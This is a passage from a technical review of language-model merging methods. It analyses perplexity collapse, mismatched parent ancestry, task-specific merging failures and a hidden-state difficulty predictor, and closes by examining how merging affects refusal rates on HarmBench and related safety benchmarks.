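| Qwen2.5-32B, safety, QwQ | 6.23 | 7.13 | 6.31 | 6.05 | 6.41 | 5.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 8.82 | 15.01 | 10.17 | 8.52 | 12.62 | 10.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 8.92 | 15.01 | 9.88 | 8.38 | 15.29 | 11.99 |
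| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 7.87 | 15.01 | 9.47 | 8.21 | 13.81 | 10.55 |

TIES and DARE failed in all three 7B Qwen merges and in none of the other six. Model size alone does not explain this well, because the Llama models are only slightly larger than the 7B Qwen models.

The linear averages suggest the same thing. Linear mode connectivity requires a mixture's loss to be roughly no higher than the worse parent's, and the loss per word is the logarithm of the perplexity. In the 7B safety merge, the average's loss is 0.38 higher than the reasoning parent's (log 45.56 − log 31.25), and the medical merge shows a similar rise. In the other seven rows, the average has a lower loss than the worse parent. One of these is the 7B finance merge, so the pattern isn't perfect.

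These perplexity figures are hard to reconcile with other results in *ReasonAny*. A model with a perplexity of 506,000 predicts text little better than random guessing, yet the paper's sample from a 7B DARE merge is fluent. DARE drops weight changes at random, so the sample could come from a different random draw than the one measured, but *ReasonAny* doesn't say so. The DARE medical merge also reportedly solved 40% of the HumanEval programming tasks, which a model with a perplexity of 750,000 could hardly do.

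### The reasoning parent's extra ancestor

The 7B distillation descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Yang and colleagues and *ReasonAny* measure its changes from Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-AI built the 14B, 32B and Llama 8B distillations directly from the general-purpose models Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, with no intermediate maths model.

Let μ be the change from mathematics pretraining and ρ the change from reasoning training:

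θ(Math) = θ(base) + μ

θ(reasoning) = θ(Math) + ρ

τ(reasoning) = θ(reasoning) − θ(base) = μ + ρ

The papers therefore count all the mathematics pretraining as part of the reasoning change. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.530 after mathematics pretraining and 0.528 after reasoning training. Reasoning training changes the weight by −0.002, but the task vector contains +0.028, which is fourteen times as large and has the opposite sign.

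TIES would probably keep this entry because it is large, and the entry could override a domain change of the opposite sign. DARE at a drop rate of 0.9 would either remove the entry or multiply it by ten. With a merge ratio of 0.3, a surviving entry would add 0.084 to the weight, three times the original change. If the user calculated the change from Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead, the same rescaling and merge ratio would subtract only 0.006.

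Mismatched ancestry is an inferred cause of these collapses. There is a precedent in the coding model to which Yu and colleagues applied DARE with the wrong base, but neither Yang and colleagues nor *ReasonAny* tests a different base for the 7B distillation.

The mismatch would hurt some methods more than others. RCP-Merging adds the reasoning parent's complete task vector, so θ(base) + τ(reasoning) recovers the reasoning parent whichever base the user subtracted. TIES and DARE alter the vector before adding it, so an error in the base affects the result. Some of RCP-Merging's lead over them may therefore come from the mismatch between these two particular models. The same could be true of ReasonAny. In its safety merges, it led TIES by an average of 45.9 points across nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks at 7B, but by only 12.8 at 14B and 9.4 at 32B. At 32B, both methods scored about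 91.5% on GSM8K, although ReasonAny solved 17 AIME problems and TIES solved 10.

### Other parents with uncertain ancestry

The reasoning model isn't the only parent whose history differs from the formula's assumption.

| Parent | Base used in the merge | Evidence about its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Safety models | Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 base | *ReasonAny* fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions |
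| MMed-Llama-3-8B (medicine) | Llama-3.1-8B | The name suggests Llama 3, not 3.1 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B (medicine) | Llama-3.1-8B | The name suggests Llama 3, not 3.1 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medicine) | Qwen2.5-7B | The name doesn't show whether it started from the base or Instruct version |
| WiroAI-Finance-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | The name gives only the family and size |

At every size, the safety models' task vectors include ordinary instruction tuning as well as safety training, so that can't explain why only the 7B merges failed.

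If the names of the two Llama medical models are accurate, their merges used weight changes measured from the wrong release of Llama, yet MMed-Llama-3-8B merged without a collapse in perplexity. A mismatch may be harmless when the two possible bases are similar enough. The finance model is also worth checking because its perplexity is more than twice that of the other 7B domain parents, which could mean a different ancestor or unusually disruptive fine-tuning.

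DeepSeek-AI's smaller 1.5B distillation started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it has the same kind of extra ancestor. When Yang and colleagues merged it with a medical model, TIES scored 22.8% on GSM8K and linear averaging scored 23.7%. Both were well below the base model's 33.3%, but TIES did only slightly worse than linear averaging. If the mismatch caused the 7B failures, its effect must depend on the models' size or on how far their weights moved.

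### Merging Qwen's own specialists

Li and colleagues ran a second test of models with mathematics pretraining, this time without a DeepSeek model. They merged three models from the Qwen2.5-7B family: the general Instruct model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They measured each model's weight changes from Qwen2.5-7B.

Their own method, FroM, gives more weight to parents that have moved further:

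τ(merged) = Σ nᵢᵏ τᵢ / Σ nᵢᵏ

Here nᵢ is the Frobenius norm of parent i's change to a weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The user sets k. At k = 0 the formula gives a plain average, and as k grows the result approaches the task vector with the largest norm. The experiments below used k = 1, so a parent whose change had ten times the norm of the other's would get ten times the weight.

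The scores are in percent, and the third column gives the higher of the two parents' scores.

| Parents | Benchmark | Better parent | Task arithmetic | FroM | TIES | DARE with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct and Maths | GSM8K | 79.1 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Maths and Coder | GSM8K | 75.7 | 0.4 | 17.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Instruct and Coder | HumanEval | 79.9 | 21.3 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
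| Instruct and Coder | MBPP | 65.4 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every merging formula did badly when one parent was the mathematics model. Li and colleagues read the outputs and found that most were incoherent or irrelevant, and TIES and DARE produced only garbled text. They suggest that extensive fine-tuning on different data had broken the linear mode connectivity between the models, though they didn't measure the loss along the straight line between their weights.

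The results for Instruct and Coder suggest that mathematics ancestry is not the only cause. Neither model descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet TIES and DARE scored zero, while the simpler formulas kept some ability. Qwen's developers also gave the coding model long further training on specialised text, so the common factor may be how far a parent's weights have moved from the base model's, whatever the subject.

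FroM's more robust results don't settle the question. FroM takes a weighted average of the parents' changes, so its merged change can't be longer than the longest of them. Task arithmetic with a ratio of 1, as used here, normally adds both changes in full. A fairer comparison would give every formula the same total change. In the merge of the Instruct and mathematics models, task arithmetic did slightly better than FroM.

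### When the changes are simply too large

DARE can destroy a model even when the models' shared ancestry is certain, because the weight changes it rescales are too large. This happened when Lan and colleagues applied it to the difference between two Qwen3 siblings whose weights were unusually far apart.

The extra mathematics pretraining might therefore matter in the 7B collapses only because it lengthens the task vector. A reasoning model trained directly from Qwen2.5-7B might fail the same way if its weights moved as far. Neither Yang and colleagues nor *ReasonAny* reports the lengths of the parents' task vectors, which would be easy to calculate from the published files.

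The size of the weight changes explains the TIES failures less well. Both papers give a ratio of 0.3 and a drop rate of 0.9 for TIES, which presumably means keeping the largest 10% of each parent's changes. By the standard formula, such a merge would alter at most a fifth of the weights, each by no more than 30% of a parent's change. A linear average with equal shares alters nearly all the weights, many by half of a parent's change. The TIES merge should therefore stay closer to Qwen2.5-7B, yet its perplexity was 2,420, compared with 46 for the average.

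One possible reason is that large changes work only in combination with the small changes that TIES discards. This fits ReasonAny's experiments, in which adding only the 10% of reasoning changes with the largest gradients wrecked the base model, even though adding all of them produces the working reasoning parent. Another possible reason is that the software applied a different ratio from the one in the paper. Some implementations of TIES divide the result by the sum of the parents' ratios, which would cancel the factor of 0.3. The configuration files for the merges would show whether this happened.

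Li and colleagues also found that the ratio matters a lot in a family that merges fairly well. When they merged three Llama 2 models by task arithmetic, raising the ratio from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered the GSM8K score from 63.5% to 42.0% but raised the score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, from 3.0% to 18.2%. They then used 1.0 for the Qwen models without extensive tuning. A lower ratio might have made some of those merges work, particularly with task arithmetic.

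### The same three models with different scores

Yang and colleagues and *ReasonAny* both merged Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using Qwen2.5-7B as the base. Both used MergeKit and reported the same ratio and drop rate. TIES and task arithmetic involve no randomness, so each method should have produced the same model in both papers if the software was the same. But the two papers' percentage scores often differ greatly.

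| Benchmark | TIES: Yang and colleagues | TIES: *ReasonAny* | Task arithmetic: Yang and colleagues | Task arithmetic: *ReasonAny* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 0.8 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.6 | 40.3 | 21.3 | 48.3 |
| PubMedQA | 22.5 | 11.0 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| MedQA | 22.5 | 30.8 | 39.3 | 33.3 |
| GPQA | 1.0 | 34.1 | 14.7 | 37.9 |

The TIES scores for GSM8K are the most striking. A model that solves 40% of programming tasks should correctly answer more than 0.8% of grade-school word problems, unless the prompt or grading is faulty. The 0.8% may also belong to another merge, because *ReasonAny* reports the same GSM8K score for its TIES safety merge, which solved no HumanEval tasks. The difference between 40.6% and 0.8% is therefore weak evidence that the TIES medical merge collapsed in one laboratory but not the other.

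Test settings probably explain some of the other differences. *ReasonAny* used OpenCompass, while Yang and colleagues don't name their test software. *ReasonAny* allowed base and domain models 4,096 tokens per answer and Yang and colleagues allowed 2,048, but neither paper states the limit for merged models.

That limit could matter a great deal on AIME. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, six merges solved no AIME problems and averaged between 673 and 1,962 tokens per answer, all below 2,048. The other five models all solved some problems and averaged more than 15,000 tokens per answer. The six may have lost the ability to reason at length, or the test may have cut their answers off. Some of the six averaged over 4,000 tokens on HumanEval, so a single limit of 2,048 can't have applied throughout. A repeat of the comparison should give every merge the reasoning parent's limit and report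 how many answers reached it.

### Position settings, tokenizers and prompts

Two models can have weight matrices of the same shape but still be incompatible in ways that the merging formula doesn't detect. One example is position encoding, which tells the model where each token sits in the text. Many current models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, use a rotary encoding that rotates pairs of numbers inside each attention head. The angle for pair i at position m is:

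angle = m × b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the head and b is a constant in the configuration file. For a pair halfway through the head, the angle is m divided by the square root of b. At position m = 100, the angle is 1 radian if b is 10,000 but only 0.1 if b is 1,000,000. A merged model can use only one value of b, so if its parents were trained with different values, some of its weights will represent the distance between words incorrectly.

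Neither Yang and colleagues nor *ReasonAny* reports this constant for the parents. A mismatch couldn't explain the 7B results by itself, because merging the same parents with task arithmetic gave a perplexity of only 26. But it could still have made those merges more fragile, which is a reason to compare the configuration files before merging.

A tokenizer splits text into numbered tokens. If token 5,000 represents different text in each parent model, merging averages two unrelated entries in their embedding tables. Models from one family usually share most of their vocabulary, so differences are most likely in the special tokens that mark the start of a user's turn or the end of an answer. A chat template arranges these tokens around each message. If the parents were trained on different templates, the merged model may respond badly to both or fail to stop generating text.

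The DARE sample in *ReasonAny* is fluent but runs on into a second question, possibly because the model failed to stop. Li and colleagues found that too many line breaks in the prompt made merged Qwen models repeat meaningless text, so the researchers kept line breaks to a minimum. Some of the garbling may therefore depend on how the tester formats a question.

The unmerged parents' scores suggest a wider problem with prompts or grading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 75.7% on GSM8K but only 1.1% on the MATH benchmark, which tests its speciality. The general Instruct model scored 16.2% on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, but 42.8% after task arithmetic combined it with the coding model. It would be wise to check that both parents score normally under the test's prompt before blaming the merge for a low score.

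### How to test the ancestry explanation

The most direct test would keep the 7B parents, formula and settings the same and change only how the user calculates the reasoning vector. It needs three merges for each formula, all added to Qwen2.5-7B along with the same medical changes:

1. The published vector, μ + ρ.
2. The reasoning change alone, ρ, measured from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.
3. The published vector scaled down to the same length as ρ.

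If only the first merge collapses, the vector's size is the likely cause. If the first and third collapse but the second doesn't, the direction of the mathematics change is causing damage that scaling can't prevent. If all three collapse, the cause must be something else, perhaps the medical changes or the software. DARE would need to be run with several random seeds, and the tester should measure perplexity on ordinary text and repetition in the model's answers.

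The second merge might be fluent but still reason poorly, because the reasoning change was learned on top of mathematics pretraining that Qwen2.5-7B lacks. To test reasoning as well as fluency, researchers would have to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same reasoning examples and merge each with the same medical model. If only the merge using Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed, that would be much stronger evidence that mismatched ancestry causes the collapse than a comparison between 7B and 14B models, which differ in many other ways.

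The same experiment could test Li and colleagues' suggestion that extensive fine-tuning makes models harder to merge. The researchers would save copies of the reasoning model at regular points in training and merge each one. If the early copies merged well and the later ones produced garbled text, they could look for the longest training that still allows a usable merge. They would also need to compare the copies' pre-merge reasoning scores, because a lightly trained model might merge easily only because it has gained little reasoning ability.

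## Task combinations that fail under every merging formula

A merged model can write fluent text and keep most of its parents' skills, yet do badly on one task no matter which formula was used to combine the weights. Cao and colleagues call this merging collapse and attribute it to the tasks rather than the formulas. Unlike the garbled output that mismatched ancestry can cause, it appears even when every parent comes from the same base model. If they are right, someone whose medical reasoning merge fails should look for a different parent before trying another formula.

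### Eight specialists in one model

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and T5 models on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language tests. For each starting model, they merged its eight specialists into one, using linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. Their merging loss on each task T is the retention ratio, described earlier, minus one:

L(T) = (merged model's score ÷ specialist's score − 1) × 100%

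If a specialist scores 80% and the merged model scores 60%, L is −25%. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | What the model decides | Specialist | Linear average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, or neither | 90.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
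| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 95.3 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence resolves a pronoun correctly | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

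Performance on QQP and WNLI fell under all five formulas at all three Qwen sizes, by 14% to 30% on QQP and 31% to 87% on WNLI. The loss on SST-2 never exceeded 4% except under DARE.

A second experiment used 64 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B from the public Lots-of-LoRAs collection. An adapter is a small set of added weights trained for one task while the base model stays unchanged. Cao and colleagues drew 25 random groups of eight adapters and merged each group by linear averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. About two-thirds of the groups lost more than 30% on their worst task, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original performance.

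### How much the formula matters

Cao and colleagues used analysis of variance to separate the effect of the task from that of the formula. This method tests whether group averages differ by more than the scatter within groups would explain. Grouping the GLUE losses by formula gave a p-value of 0.575, so they detected no difference between formulas, while grouping the losses by task gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The adapters showed the same pattern, with p-values of 0.987 for the formula and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the task.

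The p-value of 0.575 is hard to reconcile with the published losses. Across the eight starting models, DARE lost an average of 42%, while the other four formulas lost between 21% and 24%. The same test on these losses gives a p-value below one in a million for the effect of the formula. Excluding DARE raises it to about 0.9, so the claim holds for the other four formulas. Cao and colleagues don't say which losses they used in their test.

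Agreement among those four is also weaker evidence than it seems, because linear averaging and SLERP gave almost identical losses on most of these models, and task arithmetic usually did too. The analysis counts them as separate observations, which makes the task effect look more certain than it is.

All three also dilute the parents heavily. In an equal average of eight models, each specialist contributes only an eighth of its weight changes. Tasks that the base model already handles would survive this, but QQP and WNLI could fail if they depend on a large change, even without any conflict with the other tasks. The base models' scores would help test this, but Cao and colleagues don't report them. They say that some combinations still collapsed when they merged the specialists in pairs, which dilutes them much less, but they give no scores for the pairs.

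### When the merged model gives one answer to everything

The 7B merges from all five formulas scored exactly 63.2% on QQP, as did two of the 3B merges. Different models would rarely tie like this if they were judging each pair of questions. About 63% of QQP's pairs are not duplicates, so these merges were probably answering "not a duplicate" every time.

If so, the merging loss understates the damage. The linear average of the 3B models fell from 84.2% to 62.6%, a loss of 26%, even though it would have kept none of the specialist's ability to tell duplicates from non-duplicates. A fairer measure would subtract the score for always giving the most common answer from both the merged model's score and the specialist's.

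The WNLI results have a different weakness. WNLI's validation set has only 71 examples, and all the published Qwen scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 71. The linear average of the 14B models got nine right, whereas guessing between the two possible answers would get about 35. That merge must therefore have been systematically choosing the wrong answer or writing answers the grader couldn't read, and neither is the same as forgetting how to resolve pronouns.

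Some of the DARE merges clearly had trouble with the answer format. The 7B merge scored 0.0% on CoLA and SST-2, which each have two possible answers, so it had probably stopped producing recognisable labels. Reading a few dozen outputs would show whether a model that collapsed on a task had lost the skill, the label format or both.

### Predicting the loss from hidden states

Cao and colleagues propose to predict collapse by comparing the parents' hidden states, which are the activations that a layer passes on. They take five examples from each task, run every parent on all of them and measure the average distance d between each pair of parents' last-layer states. They then rescale the distances within the group:

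similarity(i, j) = (largest d − d(i, j)) ÷ (largest d − smallest d)

Similarity between specialists is scaled so that the closest pair gets 1 and the most distant pair gets 0. A task's merging difficulty score is 1 divided by its specialist's average similarity to the other specialists. In the Qwen2.5-3B group, the WNLI specialist had an average similarity of 0.205 to the other seven, for a score of 4.89. QQP scored 2.51, and the other six tasks scored between 1.47 and 1.78.

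Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the 3B specialists to compare this measure with four older ones. The older measures compare the parents' weight changes by how much they differ in size, how often their signs differ, how large the differences are where the signs conflict, and their cosine similarity. The table gives the p-value for each measure's correlation with merging loss.

| Measure | Linear average | SLERP | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
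|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in size | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.834 |
| Share of opposite signs | 0.460 | 0.408 | 0.659 | 0.379 | 0.882 |
| Size of conflicting changes | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.235 | 0.170 | 0.979 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.635 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.145 |

Only hidden-state similarity reached significance, and it did so for every formula except DARE. The paper doesn't give the correlations, but with 28 pairs a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, which accounts for roughly a third of the variation in loss. The lowest p-value for a weight measure, 0.085, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, but 28 pairs are too few to rule out weight conflict. Each specialist also appears in seven pairs, so one unusual specialist, such as WNLI's, could affect a quarter of the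 data.

The correlation for the eight-way merges depends even more on a few tasks. For the GLUE group, the published figures give a correlation of 0.89 between the difficulty scores and each task's smallest loss. Without QQP and WNLI, it falls to about 0.6 and is no longer significant with only six tasks left.

Adapter group (b) gives a clearer reason for caution. Its sixth task had a difficulty score of 8.15 and lost at least 68% under every formula, as the theory predicts. Its seventh task scored only 1.94 but lost between 40% and 55%, while its second task scored 2.78 and lost no more than 16%. The seventh task's result contradicts the paper's statement that every collapsed task had a markedly higher difficulty score. Without the sixth task, the correlation disappears.

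### Swapping out the worst task

Cao and colleagues also used the score to choose better groups. In adapter group (a), one task had a difficulty score of 5.05 and lost 70.8% of its performance in a TIES merge. They replaced it with a more compatible task, and the group's worst loss fell to 17.8%. A second replacement gave 19.1%. The highest difficulty scores in the new groups were 2.52 and 2.89.

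Almost any replacement task might have produced this large improvement. The other seven tasks in the original group had lost no more than 15.5%, so the group's worst loss would fall unless the new task also collapsed. To test the difficulty score, researchers would need to try replacements with high and low scores and see whether only the high-scoring ones collapsed.

### What the theorem proves

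The theoretical argument treats a merged model's hidden states as a compromise between those of its parents. Let Δ be the root-mean-square distance, over inputs, between the hidden states of the two parents that are furthest apart. A merged model's distortion is its average squared distance from the parent it matches worst.

With two parents, the lowest possible distortion is Δ²/4. If the merged model is at distance a from one parent and b from the other, a + b must be at least Δ, so the larger of the two distances is at least Δ/2 and the distortion is at least Δ²/4. A merged model whose hidden states lie halfway between the parents' achieves this minimum.

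For more parents, the theorem puts the minimum between two limits:

Δ²/4 ≤ minimum distortion ≤ Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

Here d is the number of values in a hidden state. When d is in the thousands, the upper limit is almost Δ²/2. The argument uses rate-distortion theory, which describes how much information a description needs to stay within a given error. A single merged model corresponds to a description with no information about which parent should answer.

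The paper states this result inconsistently. Its introduction mistakes the upper limit for a lower one, claiming that any merge that averages the parents has a distortion of at least Δ² × d / (2(d + 1)). The halfway point between two parents is a counterexample whenever d is greater than 1. The theorem itself gives Δ²/4 as the minimum for any number of parents, which can be too low. With three parents equally far apart, the best compromise is the centre of the triangle, where the distortion is Δ²/3.

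A more basic difficulty is that the theorem assumes linear mode connectivity, which concerns the loss along the line between two models, and then treats the hidden states as if they also changed linearly. Equal loss doesn't guarantee linear hidden states. Suppose a hidden value is the product of two weights, and the model answers "yes" whenever the value is positive. One parent has weights 1 and 3, and the other has 3 and 1, so both produce 3. Averaging the weights gives 2 and 2, which produces 4. All three models answer "yes", but the merged model's hidden value is 4, while the average of its parents' values is 3.

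Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied linear hidden states as a separate property, stronger than linear connectivity. They proved that if two parents have low error and this property holds, error stays low along the line between the parents. In their experiments, nearly all layers of linearly connected networks had the property, at least up to a scaling factor. But those networks were image classifiers, and each pair had learned the same task. The results make the assumption plausible for closely related models but don't establish it for language models with different skills.

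The assumption also undermines the explanation of collapse. The theorem seems to require that every mixture of the parents have low loss on all their tasks, but then no task would collapse.

Finally, the theorem concerns how well the merged model matches every parent on every input, but a useful merge has to match the medical parent only on medical questions and the mathematics parent only on mathematics. One network could in principle do both perfectly, however large Δ is. It could also solve a task using hidden states unlike either parent's. The theorem therefore sets no limit on the accuracy a merge can reach, though the distance may still be a useful warning sign.

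### Whether some models are simply hard to merge

The GLUE experiment always merged the same group of tasks, so it can't show whether QQP and WNLI are hard to merge with anything or only with the seven other tasks in that group. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue that the difficulty is a property of the individual model. They merged each adapter with several random sets of others and averaged its performance after merging. Adapters that always merged well performed about equally well whether their partners were easy or hard to merge.

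The best predictor they found was how well the base model could already do the task. Among 81 adapters that had each reached at least 99% accuracy, those for tasks the base model was already good at lost less accuracy after merging. This is partly an artefact of the measure, since a merged model that reverts towards its base still scores well on tasks the base can do. But a related pattern appeared for 639 adapters that each corrected one factual error by Llama-3.2-3B. The corrections survived merging more often when the right answer had been only slightly less likely than the model's original answer. Both results fit the dilution explanation, because a weakened change is still enough when the base model needs little change.

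Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude instead, in *Demystifying Mergeability*, that success depends on both the partner and the merging method. They merged all 190 pairs from 20 image classifiers with five methods and tried to predict the results from 28 measures of each pair. In one set of merges, the share of the parents' accuracy that the merged models kept ranged, on average, from 84% with TIES to 98% with TSV, a method that separates overlapping directions in the weight changes.

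The best predictors also varied between methods. On average, two methods shared 64% of their five most important measures, and the direction of prediction agreed 79% of the time. Song and Zheng's survey gives lower figures for this study, 46.7% and 55.3%, possibly from an earlier version. The variation between methods is indirect evidence for the main claim. A direct test would measure how often a pair that merged well with one method failed with another.

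Hidden-state distance was a much weaker predictor for these image models. On its own, its correlation with retained accuracy was −0.31 for plain averaging and −0.09 for TIES, compared with magnitudes of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 implied by Cao and colleagues' p-values. When Zhou, Zhao and colleagues combined several measures, differences between the parents' gradients were more useful than hidden-state distance. Both studies found that the cosine similarity of the weight changes is of almost no use for predicting how well a pair will merge.

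The three accounts are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. An adapter could be fragile because its base model lacks the skill, and the partner and formula could then determine how much of that skill survives merging. Rahamim and colleagues mostly used one merging algorithm designed for adapters, so they were unlikely to see large differences between formulas. When they compared three algorithms, the distribution of scores changed.

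### Using the test on a reasoning and a domain model

None of these studies included a parent model that produces long chains of thought. GLUE answers are single labels, and most of the failures could come from the merged model losing a label format or a small correction to the base model. A reasoning parent has to reason correctly over thousands of tokens, so its merges could fail in ways these experiments would not reveal.

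Song and Zheng nevertheless recommend checking hidden states before merging. Someone with one reasoning model and one medical model can't use the published difficulty score, because its formula compares distances within a group. Two models give only one distance, which is both the largest and the smallest, so the similarity becomes zero divided by zero. They can still use the unscaled distance, but Cao and colleagues give no threshold above which a merge is likely to fail.

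The test is more useful for choosing between parent models. A hospital could run one reasoning model and several medical models on the same forty or so questions, then start with the medical model whose hidden states are closest to the reasoning model's. This needs no merging and takes very little computing time. At best, it would improve the odds of a successful merge, and a low score can mislead, as the collapsed seventh task in group (b) shows.

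Differences in answer format could also account for most of the distance. At the end of a medical question, a reasoning model is about to start its working, while a medical model may be about to write an option letter, so their last-layer states would differ even if their underlying knowledge were compatible. Comparing the models at several points in the same partly written solution would reduce this problem, although nobody has shown that the resulting distance predicts whether a merge will succeed.

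Testing the base model on both skills is another check that takes little compute. Qwen2.5-7B can answer most GSM8K questions but no AIME problems, so if Rahamim and colleagues are right, a merge should keep easy mathematics and lose hard mathematics. The ReasonAny merges described earlier lost far more on AIME than on GSM8K. But harder problems may be more sensitive to any damage, so this pattern doesn't prove that the base model's knowledge is the cause.

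## What merging does to refusal and harmful answers

Benchmarks of medicine or mathematics don't measure whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests. Models learn to refuse through training, so merging can weaken refusal just as it weakens other skills. *ReasonAny* tested this by fine-tuning safety models to refuse and merging them with reasoning models. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the 7B safety parent gave harmful help 8% of the time, the reasoning parent 46%, and their task-arithmetic merge 40%. On a second benchmark, the merge was more harmful than either parent.

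### What the benchmarks measure

HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours. A classifier built on Llama 2 13B labels whether each response gives harmful help. The score is the percentage of responses labelled harmful, so lower is better.

The Safety-Tuned score comes from a smaller judge model that rates how harmful the responses are. Lower is again better, and *ReasonAny* treats 4 as the worst possible score. The paper is unclear about which requests the test used. The main text cites a collection of safety examples called Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, while an appendix describes requests with extra text intended to overcome refusals. If the main text is right, the test favours the safety parents, because the team trained them on data from the same collection.

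For the third benchmark, SafeChain, OpenAI's o4-mini rates responses from 0 (least safe) to 5 (safest). The rating also covers the chain of thought, because a reasoning model might write out harmful details there and then refuse in its answer.

### Merges that are less safe than both parents

Each cell below gives the Safety-Tuned score, followed by the HarmBench rate in percent. The reasoning parents are DeepSeek-R1 distillations.

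| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 1.18 / 8 | 1.10 / 6 | 1.20 / 4 | 0.97 / 2 |
| Reasoning parent | 1.91 / 46 | 1.66 / 21 | 1.53 / 26 | 1.68 / 30 |
| Linear average | 2.08 / 31 | 1.27 / 10 | 1.33 / 6 | 1.37 / 4 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.31 / 40 | 1.42 / 9 | 1.35 / 11 | 2.05 / 16 |
| TIES | 1.95 / 2 | 2.46 / 56 | 2.31 / 46 | 1.62 / 20 |
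| DARE | 1.54 / 0 | 1.29 / 3 | 1.29 / 6 | 1.51 / 4 |
| LED-Merging | 2.41 / 36 | 1.84 / 35 | 1.57 / 33 | 2.93 / 2 |
| ReasonAny | 1.19 / 8 | 1.10 / 3 | 1.23 / 4 | 0.84 / 2 |

The 7B TIES and DARE merges produced garbled text, so their low HarmBench rates are no sign of safety.

At 7B, the task arithmetic merge was worse than both parents on only one of the two tests, so the larger TIES merges are better evidence that merging can make a model less safe than either parent. The 14B TIES merge gave harmful help 56% of the time, compared with 6% and 21% for its parents, and it also had the worst Safety-Tuned score of the three. The 32B merge showed the same pattern. Both TIES merges had perplexities of about 7, so they were writing fluent text.

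One reason a merged model can be more or less safe than both its parents is that its weights may not lie between theirs. For task arithmetic, the team used a merge ratio of 0.3 for each parent, which is equivalent to averaging the parents and then moving the result 40% of the way back towards the base model. The base model has had no safety training, so this merge may be less safe than a plain average. The results mostly fit this explanation, as task arithmetic has a worse Safety-Tuned score than linear averaging in all four columns and a higher HarmBench rate in three. The team also found that raising ReasonAny's own merge ratio from 0.1 to 1 improved both safety scores.

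The DARE results fit less well. At the same ratio, DARE produces the same weights as task arithmetic on average, yet in models above 7B its merges were about as safe as the linear averages. The software may have applied a higher ratio than the paper reports, as suggested earlier for TIES.

A merged model can be more harmful than either parent even when its compliance rate and the usefulness of its answers both fall between theirs, because a response counts as harmful only if the model complies and the answer is useful. Suppose one parent complies with 10% of harmful requests and gives useful help in 90% of those cases, for a harmful-response rate of 9%. The other complies with 90% but gives useful help in only 20% of those cases, for a rate of 18%. A merge halfway between them on both measures would comply with 50% and give useful help in 55% of those cases, for a rate of 27.5%.

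ReasonAny's merges matched their safety parents closely at every size. Without the step that selects safety weights, the 7B merge's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 8% to 18%. Errors elsewhere in the paper's tables make these scores uncertain, but if they are right, a twentieth of the safety parent's weight changes is enough to reproduce its refusals. The paper gives no safety scores for its medical and finance merges, so it doesn't show whether a medical reasoning model made this way would refuse anything.

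### When safety holds, and when one parent spoils it

Some simple merges also stayed safe. The linear averages of the 14B, 32B and Llama models kept the refusals and gave harmful help in 10%, 6% and 4% of cases, close to the rates of their safety parents. However, they lost most of the long reasoning and solved only 4, 5 and 2 AIME problems, while the reasoning parents solved 19, 22 and 10.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested how merging in ordinary skills affects refusal. They merged three instruction-tuned models with a mathematics fine-tune, using four formulas and five merge ratios, and tested the merged models on 400 HarmBench requests. A response counted as harmful only if two judge models agreed. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 20% of requests harmfully and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 17%. Merging in mathematics never raised either rate and lowered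 them to as little as 9% and 7% respectively. The researchers attribute most of this improvement to scoring errors on copyright requests, so the safest conclusion is that merging did not weaken refusal. Qwen merged with a coding model was almost as safe as the original, with a rate of 24% compared with 20%.

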